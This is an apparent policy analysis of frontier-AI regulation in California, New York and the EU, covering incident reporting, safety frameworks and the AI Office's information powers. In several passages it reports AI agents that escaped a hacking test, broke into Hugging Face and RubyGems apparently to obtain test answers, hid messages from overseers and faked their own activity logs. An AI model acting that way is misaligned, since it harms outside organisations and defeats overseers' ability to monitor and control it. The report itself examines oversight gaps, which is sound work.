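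The largest developers no longer defend a purely voluntary system either. OpenAI said in September that it was lobbying Congress for mandatory national safety requirements, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Anthropic has proposed a government testing regime modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Their support isn't purely public-spirited, because established companies can afford such rules more easily than new competitors can.

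They may also want a federal law that replaces stricter state ones. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined OpenAI's proposal and found that it describes preemption, the power of federal law to override state law, in far more detail than the measurement methods, the thresholds or the institutions that would do the assessing. ARI's coalition asked Congress to set a minimum that states may exceed. This choice matters because Illinois already requires audits of frontier developers, and replacing those audits with a weak federal test would leave the government knowing less than before.

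The institute's criticism also supports the best practical argument against compulsion now, that most of what a testing regime needs does not yet exist. A centre with $10 million a year and no permanent director could not examine every frontier model thoroughly in three weeks. If the law required its approval anyway, the centre would have to delay releases or approve models without examining them properly, and a hurried approval could reassure people more than it should. This is a reason to fund the testers before making their approval a condition of release. It is a much weaker argument against requiring developers to hand over the model and their own red-team records, which would help even a small staff decide where to look.

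## California and New York: published safety frameworks and incident reports

While Congress debates whether developers must hand over their models, California already requires them to publish how they manage severe risks and to follow what they publish. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which has largely the same rules, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Neither law requires developers to submit models for testing or hire auditors.

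In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener, which would have required yearly outside audits and a kill switch for models. Newsom then convened the experts who wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, with its "trust but verify" approach, and Wiener based SB 53 on their advice. According to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to put SB 53 into practice, AI changes so quickly that detailed rules may soon be wrong, but a legislature that waits for certainty may act too late. The law therefore leaves safety practices to the companies, which have most of the expertise, and collects evidence for later laws.

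### What developers must publish and report

Both laws apply to a "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. Each time the developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish a short report with basic facts such as the model's intended uses. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state, and it may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

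Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must write, publish and comply with a safety framework. AGORA's copy of SB 53 lists ten subjects the framework has to cover, including how the company decides that a model is capable enough to be dangerous and how it protects unreleased weights. Their report on each new model must also summarise the risk assessments they made under the framework, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. Every three months they must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models.

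A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only cases where the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

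| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025; amended 27 March 2026 |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has grounds for a reasonable belief |
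| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | The same |
| Summaries of internal risks | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the office agrees to |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

The incident deadlines differ in when they start as well as in length. Suppose engineers find strong signs of an incident on 1 March and confirm it on 10 March. In New York, the developer would have to report by 4 March. In California, it could argue that it "discovered" the incident only on 10 March, and report on 25 March.

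According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), New York's Department of Financial Services can write whatever rules it needs to implement the act, while California's law gives its agency no such broad power. Large developers must register with the New York office, renew the registration every two years and pay for the office's work. A developer that doesn't register, or gives false information, risks a penalty of $1,000 a day.

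The fines are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with just over $500 million, whereas the EU can fine a large platform up to 6% of its turnover. In both states, only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, and only against large developers. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but neither law sets a fine for failing to do so.

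### How a company's own rules become binding

To win a case, the attorney general only has to prove that the company failed to do what it promised in its framework, not that a model is dangerous. Suppose a company promises in its framework that outside biologists will test every model before release. Neither state requires that test, but if the company skips it, it has broken its duty to comply with its own framework. If it also announces that it followed the framework, it has probably made a false statement. The laws excuse false statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances, but they don't excuse breaking the framework on those grounds.

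Requiring developers to follow their published safety frameworks and describe them truthfully can catch a company that secretly breaks its promises, provided someone finds out. It does not address a weak framework that the company follows. For example, a developer might promise extra safeguards only for models that can design a new pathogen without any human help. If its latest model could guide a novice through making a known pathogen but fell short of that threshold, the developer could release it without the safeguards and still comply with its framework and describe it truthfully. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier draft of SB 53 stated that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these frameworks.

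A company can also weaken its framework later, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, recently found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models crossed certain red lines, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

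The mechanism also gives lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague, because a vague promise is harder to break. New York tries to counter this with stricter wording. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject, whereas the amended text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. The department could use its rulemaking power to define how much detail is enough.

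In September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year, as Nolan and Forlini (2026) report in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. The dispute arose from OpenAI's promise, in the framework it published in May, to assess each new model in four categories, including cyber offence and loss of control, and to assign it a risk tier from one to three in each. OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 in preview, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for any of them.

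OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It had assessed the models under an older policy, its Preparedness Framework, and had placed Astra at that policy's highest level of cyber risk. The company said the newer document explains how its practices "align with specific regulatory requirements". But the Midas Project says the older policy has no assessment for loss of control.

On the facts Nolan and Forlini report, the accusation looks fairly strong. If OpenAI never assigned the tiers, it doesn't seem to have followed its framework. If it assigned them privately, its published reports seem to lack results that the law requires. OpenAI's best defence is probably that the framework promises less than the Midas Project thinks. If a court found one violation for each release, the fines would total at most $3 million. Still, the Midas Project could make its case without access to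 OpenAI's systems, by comparing the company's promise with its published reports.

Redaction makes such comparisons harder. A developer may remove passages from its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. The attorney general may be able to get that text in a lawsuit, but neither law requires an official to routinely check whether the redactions were justified.

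### What counts as a critical safety incident

California and New York use the same definition for the incidents that developers must report. It covers four kinds of event:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
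- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had escaped onto the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to find the test's answers. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California's Office of Emergency Services concluded OpenAI did not have to report the breach. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, attribute this to the law's narrow definition of a reportable incident, which centres on death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from a model's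 behaviour outside an evaluation.

Their explanation is hard to dispute for most of the definition. OpenAI did lose control of its agents, but loss of control counts only if someone is hurt. An unsupervised cyberattack is one way a catastrophic risk can materialise, but it would have to cause harm on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and a break-in at a single company will rarely cause nearly that much.

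The clause on deception is less clear. According to Pho, outside researchers whom OpenAI let in found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. The law excludes only evaluations designed to make a model deceive its developer. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, so on a literal reading the exclusion may not apply, although KQED reads the law as expressly excluding this kind of evaluation. Whether the clause covers the incident would then depend on whether the deception demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk", which the law does not define.

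The state could reasonably decide that the breach "did not meet the threshold", as Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August. But he said this before the researchers published their findings later that month. The office kept to its position in September. A spokesperson told Pho that the law isn't meant to require a report each time an AI company has a security problem.

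An unclear definition matters more here than in most laws because the developer applies it first. If the company decides that an event doesn't qualify, it files nothing, and the state may never learn of the event. Members of the public can also report incidents, so Hugging Face could have tried. But California's office can choose whether to review the public's reports, while it must review those from developers.

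New York's stricter 72-hour deadline would have made no difference, since developers don't have to report events outside the definition.

Legislators deliberately narrowed the reporting duty. San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* reported in September 2025 that they had weakened a provision on reporting hacking incidents before passing the bill. SB 53's whistleblower protections still use a slightly broader definition, which also covers theft of a model's weights that only damages property. Another change strengthened the law by lowering the threshold for catastrophic risk, which the earlier draft analysed by the Assembly had set at more than 100 deaths.

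The office's concern about volume is reasonable, because large companies deal with minor security problems all the time and too many reports could hide the serious ones. But legislators could require developers to report attacks by their own models on outside organisations without requiring a report for every stolen password. Few such attacks are public so far, and a state would learn the most about loss of control from them.

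OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August 2026 it said that California should amend the law to "expand safeguards", as Chen (2026) reports in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Its suggestions included monitoring the most capable models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and improving cybersecurity throughout development, according to Сизов (2026) in *OpenAI закликає Каліфорнію посилити законопроект про безпеку штучного інтелекту*.

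Monitoring would have helped here, since Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own test. But monitoring alone would not close the reporting gap, because a developer could detect an escape within minutes and still have no duty to tell the state unless legislators also changed the definition. Wiener told Pho that his vetoed bill would have covered the breach. He is not a neutral judge of that, but the audits the bill required would at least have given an outsider a regular reason to look at OpenAI's safety practices.

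### What the first year has revealed

The number of incident reports California has received is not public. California and New York both exempt these reports, and the summaries of internal risks, from their public records laws. California's Office of Emergency Services must produce an anonymised incident summary every year from January 2027, and New York's office must do the same from January 2028. Because there are so few frontier developers, officials may have to leave out a lot of detail to keep the companies anonymous.

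Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the Hugging Face breach. He could bring a case under SB 53 without relying on the duty to report incidents. The law also requires a large developer's framework to cover the risks of using its models internally, including the risk that they get around oversight, so Bonta could ask whether OpenAI did what it promised in its framework.

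Most of what the public knows about such incidents comes from companies that chose to disclose them, or from their victims. Pho writes that in September Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which had not been public before. SB 53 did not require a report of that incident either. KQED points out that other developers' silence doesn't show that their models have never escaped.

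Federal action could change which incident reports the states receive. Davis Wright Tremaine considers both laws likely targets of President Trump's order to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". The laws also let a developer report incidents under a federal rule instead, if the state has designated that rule as at least equally strict. New York would still get a copy of every report, but California's law doesn't require copies, so its office might not learn of some incidents.

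### Powerful models below the threshold

Anthropic said in December 2026 that most of that year's Claude models fell below the 10^26 threshold, which matters greatly for SB 53's coverage because the law's duties mostly depend on that threshold.

The operations counted toward the threshold include those used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material changes, so developers can't get under it by splitting training into stages. A model that takes 7 × 10^25 operations in its original run and 2 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning has a total of 9 × 10^25, so it isn't a frontier model. If the developer later adds 2 × 10^25 more, the total rises to 1.1 × 10^26 and the law applies.

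A single model above the threshold makes its maker a frontier developer. Anthropic said "most", not "all", so it has probably trained at least one such model and is still covered. But the main duties, which are the safety framework, release reports and incident reports, apply only to models above the threshold. Anthropic could therefore release a record-setting model below the threshold without the report that SB 53 requires for a weaker model above it. If the record-setting model then deceived its developers, the law would only "encourage" Anthropic to tell the state. A company that had never trained a model above the threshold would have no duties under the law, however good its models were.

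The Carnegie Endowment (2025) predicted this soon after Newsom signed the law. At the time, outside analysts thought that only a few models exceeded 10^26, including some from OpenAI and xAI, and expected other major developers to follow soon. The Carnegie Endowment also gave DeepSeek's latest models as an example of a risk that has little to do with size. They fell below the threshold, although US government tests had found them far easier to hijack and jailbreak than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

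Lowering the threshold to 10^25, as Anthropic recommends, would cover many of these models again, at least until training becomes more efficient. Other proposals use spending thresholds. New York's original bill also covered models that cost about $100 million to train, and some smaller ones that cost at least $5 million, according to the Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*. A bill in Michigan would drop the compute threshold and cover any company that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model.

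A cost threshold for each model has much the same weakness as a compute threshold, because a method that saves computation usually saves money too. Michigan's approach, based on total spending, should work better because a developer that trains many efficient models still spends a great deal overall. Accountants also already check company spending, whereas nobody outside the company checks its training compute. However, Michigan's approach could also cover a company that spends heavily on models of no special concern.

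California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify this. A compute threshold meets the first criterion but not the second, and a capability test can't meet the first, so it is hard to satisfy both. The department can't change the threshold itself, so it stays at 10^26 operations until the legislature acts.

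## The EU's power to demand information from makers of general-purpose models

The EU already uses the lower threshold that Anthropic recommends, 10^25 operations, so the AI Act's duties for models with "systemic risk" probably apply to many of the Claude models that California's law doesn't cover. The act also lets the European Commission send a developer questions, demand access to a model and fine the company for a misleading answer, powers that California's Office of Emergency Services lacks.

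The European Commission exercises its powers over developers of general-purpose models through its AI Office. The developers' duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026.

### What every provider must keep on file

Article 53 covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model generally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, images or video. The provider must keep up-to-date technical documentation on the model's design, training data, test results, and the computing power and energy used to train it. The provider must give this documentation to the AI Office on request, but doesn't have to file it anywhere otherwise.

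Providers must also give companies that build products on their model enough information to understand what it can and can't do. They must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of their training content using a template from the AI Office. A provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence doesn't have to produce the technical documentation or the information for other companies, unless the model poses systemic risk.

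The public summary of training data has been the first requirement to cause problems. Many developers have published only sketchy information, or none, according to Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026).

### Further duties for models with systemic risk

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the 10^25 threshold, or of learning that a model will cross it. Providers usually know in advance because they have to reserve the computing power. The Commission can therefore learn of a model while it is still in training.

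Article 55 gives providers of these models four more duties. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including "adversarial testing", the act's term for red teaming. They must assess and reduce systemic risks, including those from the model's development. They must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". And they must protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

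A serious incident can be a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The definition has no minimum of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, so it covers much more than California's definition. The difference has already affected the reporting of one event. OpenAI notified the EU under the AI Act of its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, Euractiv reported, while California's office concluded that the company did not have to report it.

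### The Code of Practice

Article 55 doesn't specify how many tests are enough or how many days count as undue delay. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, fills in many of these details. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

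Signing the Code is voluntary. A company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies, and the Commission's guidelines warn that it may receive more requests for information. The Code doesn't bring the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard does, but the AI Office concentrates on whether signatories keep to it. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026). In 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign any part of the Code.

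Under the safety chapter, a signatory must write a safety framework and give the AI Office the full text. The framework must cover at least four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It must also describe who in the company is responsible for them. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses this one requirement and includes a detailed checklist for it. The Code distinguishes four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the owners, and providing assurance that the system works.

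The signatory must also give the AI Office a "model report" by the time it places a model on the EU market, explaining why it considers the risks acceptable and what would change that conclusion. The report includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so officials can judge whether the questions were hard enough. The signatory may redact the AI Office's copy only where national security law requires it.

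The AI Office doesn't have to approve the report before the model is released. A signatory acting in good faith may send a shorter interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days later. Europeans may therefore use a model for three weeks before any official has read the full evidence that it is safe.

The Code also sets deadlines for incident reports. A company must report serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten and most other serious harm within 15. It must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The deadline for the first report runs from the day the company learns that its model was involved, so a company that monitors its agents poorly gets more time. After the Hugging Face break-in, for example, OpenAI's five days would have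 begun when it connected the intrusion to its own test, not when Hugging Face noticed the intruder.

Before releasing a model, a company must have it tested by qualified independent evaluators as well as its own staff, with two exceptions. It doesn't need outside evaluators if the model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process, or if it searched early and found nobody suitable, for example after a public call open for 20 business days. The second exception is understandable in a field with few evaluators, but a company could use it often until it is settled who counts as qualified. The AI Office has asked experts to help it develop the qualification requirements, according to a European Commission invitation to a workshop on the subject.

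After release, the signatory must give some independent evaluators free access to its most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards.

### From a question to a fine

The act sets out the enforcement powers in Articles 91, 92, 93 and 101. Before using its powers under Articles 91, 92 or 93, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company. It also holds less formal talks, which the European Commission calls the office's "first tool of choice", and turns to its formal powers when those talks aren't enough.

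The request for information is the mildest of these powers. Under Article 91, the Commission may ask for the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require, or for anything else it needs to assess whether the company complies. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and mention the fines for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. The article doesn't prescribe the length of the deadline. Lawyers may answer on the company's behalf, but the company remains fully responsible for what they write.

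Suppose the AI Office asks a developer whether its hacking tests run on computers without internet access. The developer's written policy requires this, so without checking with its engineers, it replies that they all do. But a configuration error has left one test connected. The Commission could fine the company for that answer even if no model escaped, because negligence is enough. That risk gives the company a reason to investigate its practices before it replies.

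If the answers aren't sufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. It can also start an evaluation to investigate systemic risks, even if the company's answers are sufficient. Article 92 provides for access through an API (an interface that lets software send inputs to a model and receive its outputs) and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

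The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure and specifies how far that access can go. The Commission may ask for access to the model's weights and the infrastructure that hosts it, and for the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. It may also ask for every level of access that the company's own employees have. Chinese officials, by comparison, get accounts to try a chatbot before release. The Commission can also make the company turn off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. Otherwise, the developer could read the test questions and train the next version to answer them.

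The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the work, and the developer may object to an expert if it gives reasons. When judging experts' independence, the Commission must consider shared ownership or staff and any contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. This test is stricter than New York's rule for audits of hiring tools in one respect, since it also covers contracts with the developer's competitors. But many people who know how to test frontier models have worked for one of the few companies that make them, so the Commission may have trouble finding experts without such ties.

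Article 93 lets the Commission request that a provider comply with its documentation and copyright duties, or that it restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can also request that a provider reduce a systemic risk, but only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". A provider may offer its own commitments during a structured dialogue, and the Commission can then make them binding, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

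The AI Office depends on the evaluators to meet the condition attached to risk reduction. Without a convincing evaluation, it will struggle to order a specific safeguard, however worrying the company's answers are. The procedural rules also let the Commission order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market, if it sees an urgent risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the act.

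*Article 101* lists four grounds for a fine: breaking the act's rules for general-purpose models, failing to answer a request or answering it wrongly, failing to carry out a measure, and refusing access for an evaluation. The maximum is whichever is higher:

maximum fine = 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million

The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, compared with $1 million for a violation of California's law. A start-up with a turnover of €50 million could be fined €15 million, which is 30% of its turnover, although the Commission must keep fines proportionate.

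### Secrets and the right to reply

A complete reply may reveal a developer's best training methods and where its defences are weakest, so developers have good reason to worry about who sees it. Article 78 of the act requires officials to request only the data they strictly need, protect it, and delete it once they no longer need it. Outside experts must accept the same duty of confidentiality and show that they have adequate security before the Commission appoints them.

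The procedural rules also make it risky for a company to label everything secret. The Commission can require the company to justify each claim of confidentiality, provide a redacted copy and describe each passage it removed. If the company doesn't, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential. If the Commission decides to disclose a passage, the company has a week to object.

Before fining a company, the Commission must send it preliminary findings. The company then has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. It may see the documents mentioned in the findings, with other people's secrets removed. A few named outside lawyers and technical experts may normally see the whole file unredacted, except for the Commission's internal papers, but they can't share its contents with the company.

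This arrangement protects a competitor or a customer who gave the Commission evidence, but a company's executives may have to defend the company against documents they can't read in full. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document even from the outside lawyers, if the harm from disclosing it would outweigh the benefit to the defence.

The Commission has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine, and each request for information restarts the five years. If a breach ended on 1 September 2026 and the Commission sent a request on 1 March 2027, it would have until 1 March 2032. Further requests could extend the deadline to 1 September 2036 at the latest, not counting time spent in court. The period is long for AI, but it allows for evidence that takes years to surface.

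### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* says that each was titled "Simple request for information" but that they were less simple than the title suggests. Mätzler's firm represents AI providers in the EU and has an interest in making compliance sound demanding, but it also had direct experience of the requests.

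Under EU competition law, a company may ignore a "simple" request for information, although the Commission can fine it for a misleading answer and can follow up with a binding decision. The AI Act doesn't make this distinction, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with any request under Article 91. In practice, the Commission seems to have kept some of the gentler procedure. Euractiv reports that it can send a second request if a company doesn't reply, and that the company risks a fine if it ignores that one too.

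Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, told Euractiv about the requests within days, and the Commission confirmed them on 1 September. The confirmation followed a summer of incidents with AI agents. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) quoted Virkkunen as saying she was ready to take every step needed to make companies comply.

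More than 30 companies received questions, but not all received the same ones. The larger group consisted of developers that had not published the training summary or had not answered earlier informal questions, and they had to explain how they comply with copyright rules. Only some makers of the most advanced models also had to answer questions on safety and security.

Virkkunen said the safety questions concerned how developers stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model. The Commission also asked how much access developers give outside evaluators, what they do with recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor a model after release. These topics closely match the duties in Article 55 and the Code, so a signatory that has followed the Code should have most of the answers on file.

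In September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that the requests had gone mainly to firms not yet in informal contact with the AI Office, according to Cornelißen. The Commission was already talking to OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies behind the summer's incidents, and would not say whether either had received a request.

In Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), Luca Bertuzzi reported in October that the Commission was investigating both companies. They had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office had judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Virkkunen mentioned the requests in a speech in Dublin on 14 October without naming the recipients. On 9 October, she had said that the Commission wanted to know whether developers run their models in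 environments the models can't break out of.

The order of events follows the act's design, which calls for voluntary talks first and a formal demand if they fall short. The outcome is less clear, because the October reports describe questions to OpenAI and Anthropic but no finding that either broke the act. On 11 September, Regnier had said it was "high time" for providers to get their house in order, and reminded them that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases.

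According to Soares, the Commission acknowledged that OpenAI had not filed a report on an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and reached RubyGems, a service that distributes software. Soares writes that the act required a report. The duty to report was already in force by then, but the Commission's power to fine was not, which could complicate any penalty. In September OpenAI reported that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Regnier would not say when that report had arrived, although the date determines whether the company met its duty to report without undue delay.

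### Models that have not left the laboratory

The investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic concerns incidents that happened during tests, before the models were on the EU market. The act does not make clear whether it applies to such incidents, and lawyers disagree. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a blog post that relays the Euronews report, quotes both sides.

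Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, argues that the act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. The text gives his view considerable support. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development of a model before its provider places it on the market or puts it into service. Article 3(63), which defines a general-purpose AI model, also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before the models reach the market.

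Under the act, a model is made available only when someone supplies it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity. OpenAI did not supply its agents to Hugging Face, which counts against the argument that an agent reaches the market by breaking into a European company's computers. Scannell calls it "a bit of a stretch" to say that an escaped agent has been put into service, and he says lawmakers never envisaged such escapes.

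The Commission has given two slightly different defenses of its authority. In September it told Tech Policy Press, which published Soares's article, that providers must assess and reduce systemic risk throughout a model's life, beginning with its first large training run. In October an anonymous official gave Euronews a narrower account, saying that the Commission will not enforce the act in the testing phase, but that the act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. According to Euronews, the Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a lab. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU.

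The broader reading also has some support in the text. Article 55 covers risks that stem from the "development" of a model, which would make little sense if a provider could ignore everything that happened before release. The duty to notify the Commission can begin before training has finished. The exclusion in Article 2(8) does not cover "testing in real world conditions". The drafters probably had planned trials in mind, so a court might not count a failed laboratory test as real-world testing. But a developer would struggle to argue that the test was still confined to the laboratory while its agents were inside another company's systems.

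These provisions apply most clearly to a model that the developer later sells in the EU. At that point, the AI Office can ask how the developer managed risks throughout training. The provisions give much weaker support for action against a model that never leaves the company. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the act is "product legislation", built around the moment when a product reaches the market.

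If, as the official says, the act becomes enforceable only when an escaped model affects the market, the AI Office can't require better containment until containment has failed. The comparison with a virus weakens the Commission's case, because biosafety rules apply before anything escapes. But applying the act to every experiment would go against the lawmakers' clear wish to leave research alone, and universities and small companies would have reason to object.

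The dispute matters more for any fine than for the information requests. OpenAI and Anthropic already sell other models in the EU, and Article 91 lets the Commission ask for whatever it needs to assess "compliance of the provider". Questions about containment and security are relevant to those models too, because each company protects all its own models. The AI Office can therefore make a good case for its questions even if Scannell is right about the escaped agents. To fine a company for the escape itself, the Commission would have to persuade EU judges that the act covers the escape, and that looks doubtful on the present text.

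A recall would also achieve little against a model that isn't on sale. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, pointed out to Soares that a provider can say it has shut down the model and now uses another. Pandit suggests checking whether companies keep their commitments under the Code, such as reassessing risks after a serious incident. He also wants the regulators to clarify which safeguards they could require, possibly including limits on internet access until a developer has fixed the problem. Requiring such safeguards seems more useful than threatening a recall, though the Commission would still need a legal basis to impose them on a model in testing.

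### Who will read the answers

The AI Office has a small staff for the powers it holds. Before those powers took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández). In late July, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit responsible for evaluations had 36 people. The first round had more than 30 recipients, so the unit has about one evaluator for each company. Most of these companies have far more engineers than the AI Office has employees.

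That may be enough to read replies and notice missing documents, but not to examine every frontier model with the access that the procedural rules allow. An evaluator who gets a model's weights still needs computers to run it, secure rooms and people who know what to look for. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the act, told Soares that the AI Office has the legal powers but needs political backing, resources and technical expertise from the Commission. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute considers the information requests a necessary first step that can't enforce the act by themselves.

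The AI Office is getting more outside help. In a July plan on AI and cybersecurity, the European Commission (2026) promised to help establish an EU evaluation capacity that would support the office. Cornelißen reports that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 10 September and was testing both. The AI Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser for testing and evaluation.

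The act provides for a scientific panel, whose 60 members advise on models, their risks and methods of assessment, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission sets up independent experts to support application of EU rules*. The panel can ask the Commission to request information it needs for its work. It can also issue a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, which can lead directly to an evaluation under Article 92. Independent experts can thus prompt an inquiry that the AI Office might have put off, although the Commission still decides whether to act.

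Most of the panel's members are academics who serve in a personal capacity for renewable terms of 24 months, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*. On 9 October 2026 they held a special meeting on incidents in which developers had lost control of models. Bot Mutiny, citing Euronews, reports that they warned that leading developers had inadequate cybersecurity and safety practices, and that many incidents may go unreported. The warning explains why the AI Office asked about containment, though a warning at a meeting doesn't have the legal effect of a qualified alert.

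The AI Office has opened three channels through which it could learn of unreported incidents: a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a way for companies that build on a model to report problems with it. An engineer who knows a test went wrong could give the office the test's date and the system's name, and the office could then ask the developer for the logs.

People will use these channels only if they trust the Commission to protect them. The same problem arises in separate procedural rules that the Commission is preparing for AI systems, as opposed to models. In the Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), Uuk and Eliška Andrš ask for stronger protection of third parties who give the Commission information. The RubyGems incident already shows the need for such sources, since it was researchers who published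 an account of the attack on 11 September, four months after it happened.

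## Outside investigators at OpenAI and Anthropic without a legal right of access

The AI Office can compel a developer to answer its questions but has few people to examine the answers. In 2026, a handful of private researchers with no legal powers worked inside OpenAI and Anthropic because the companies invited them. Most came from METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents.

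### The terms at OpenAI

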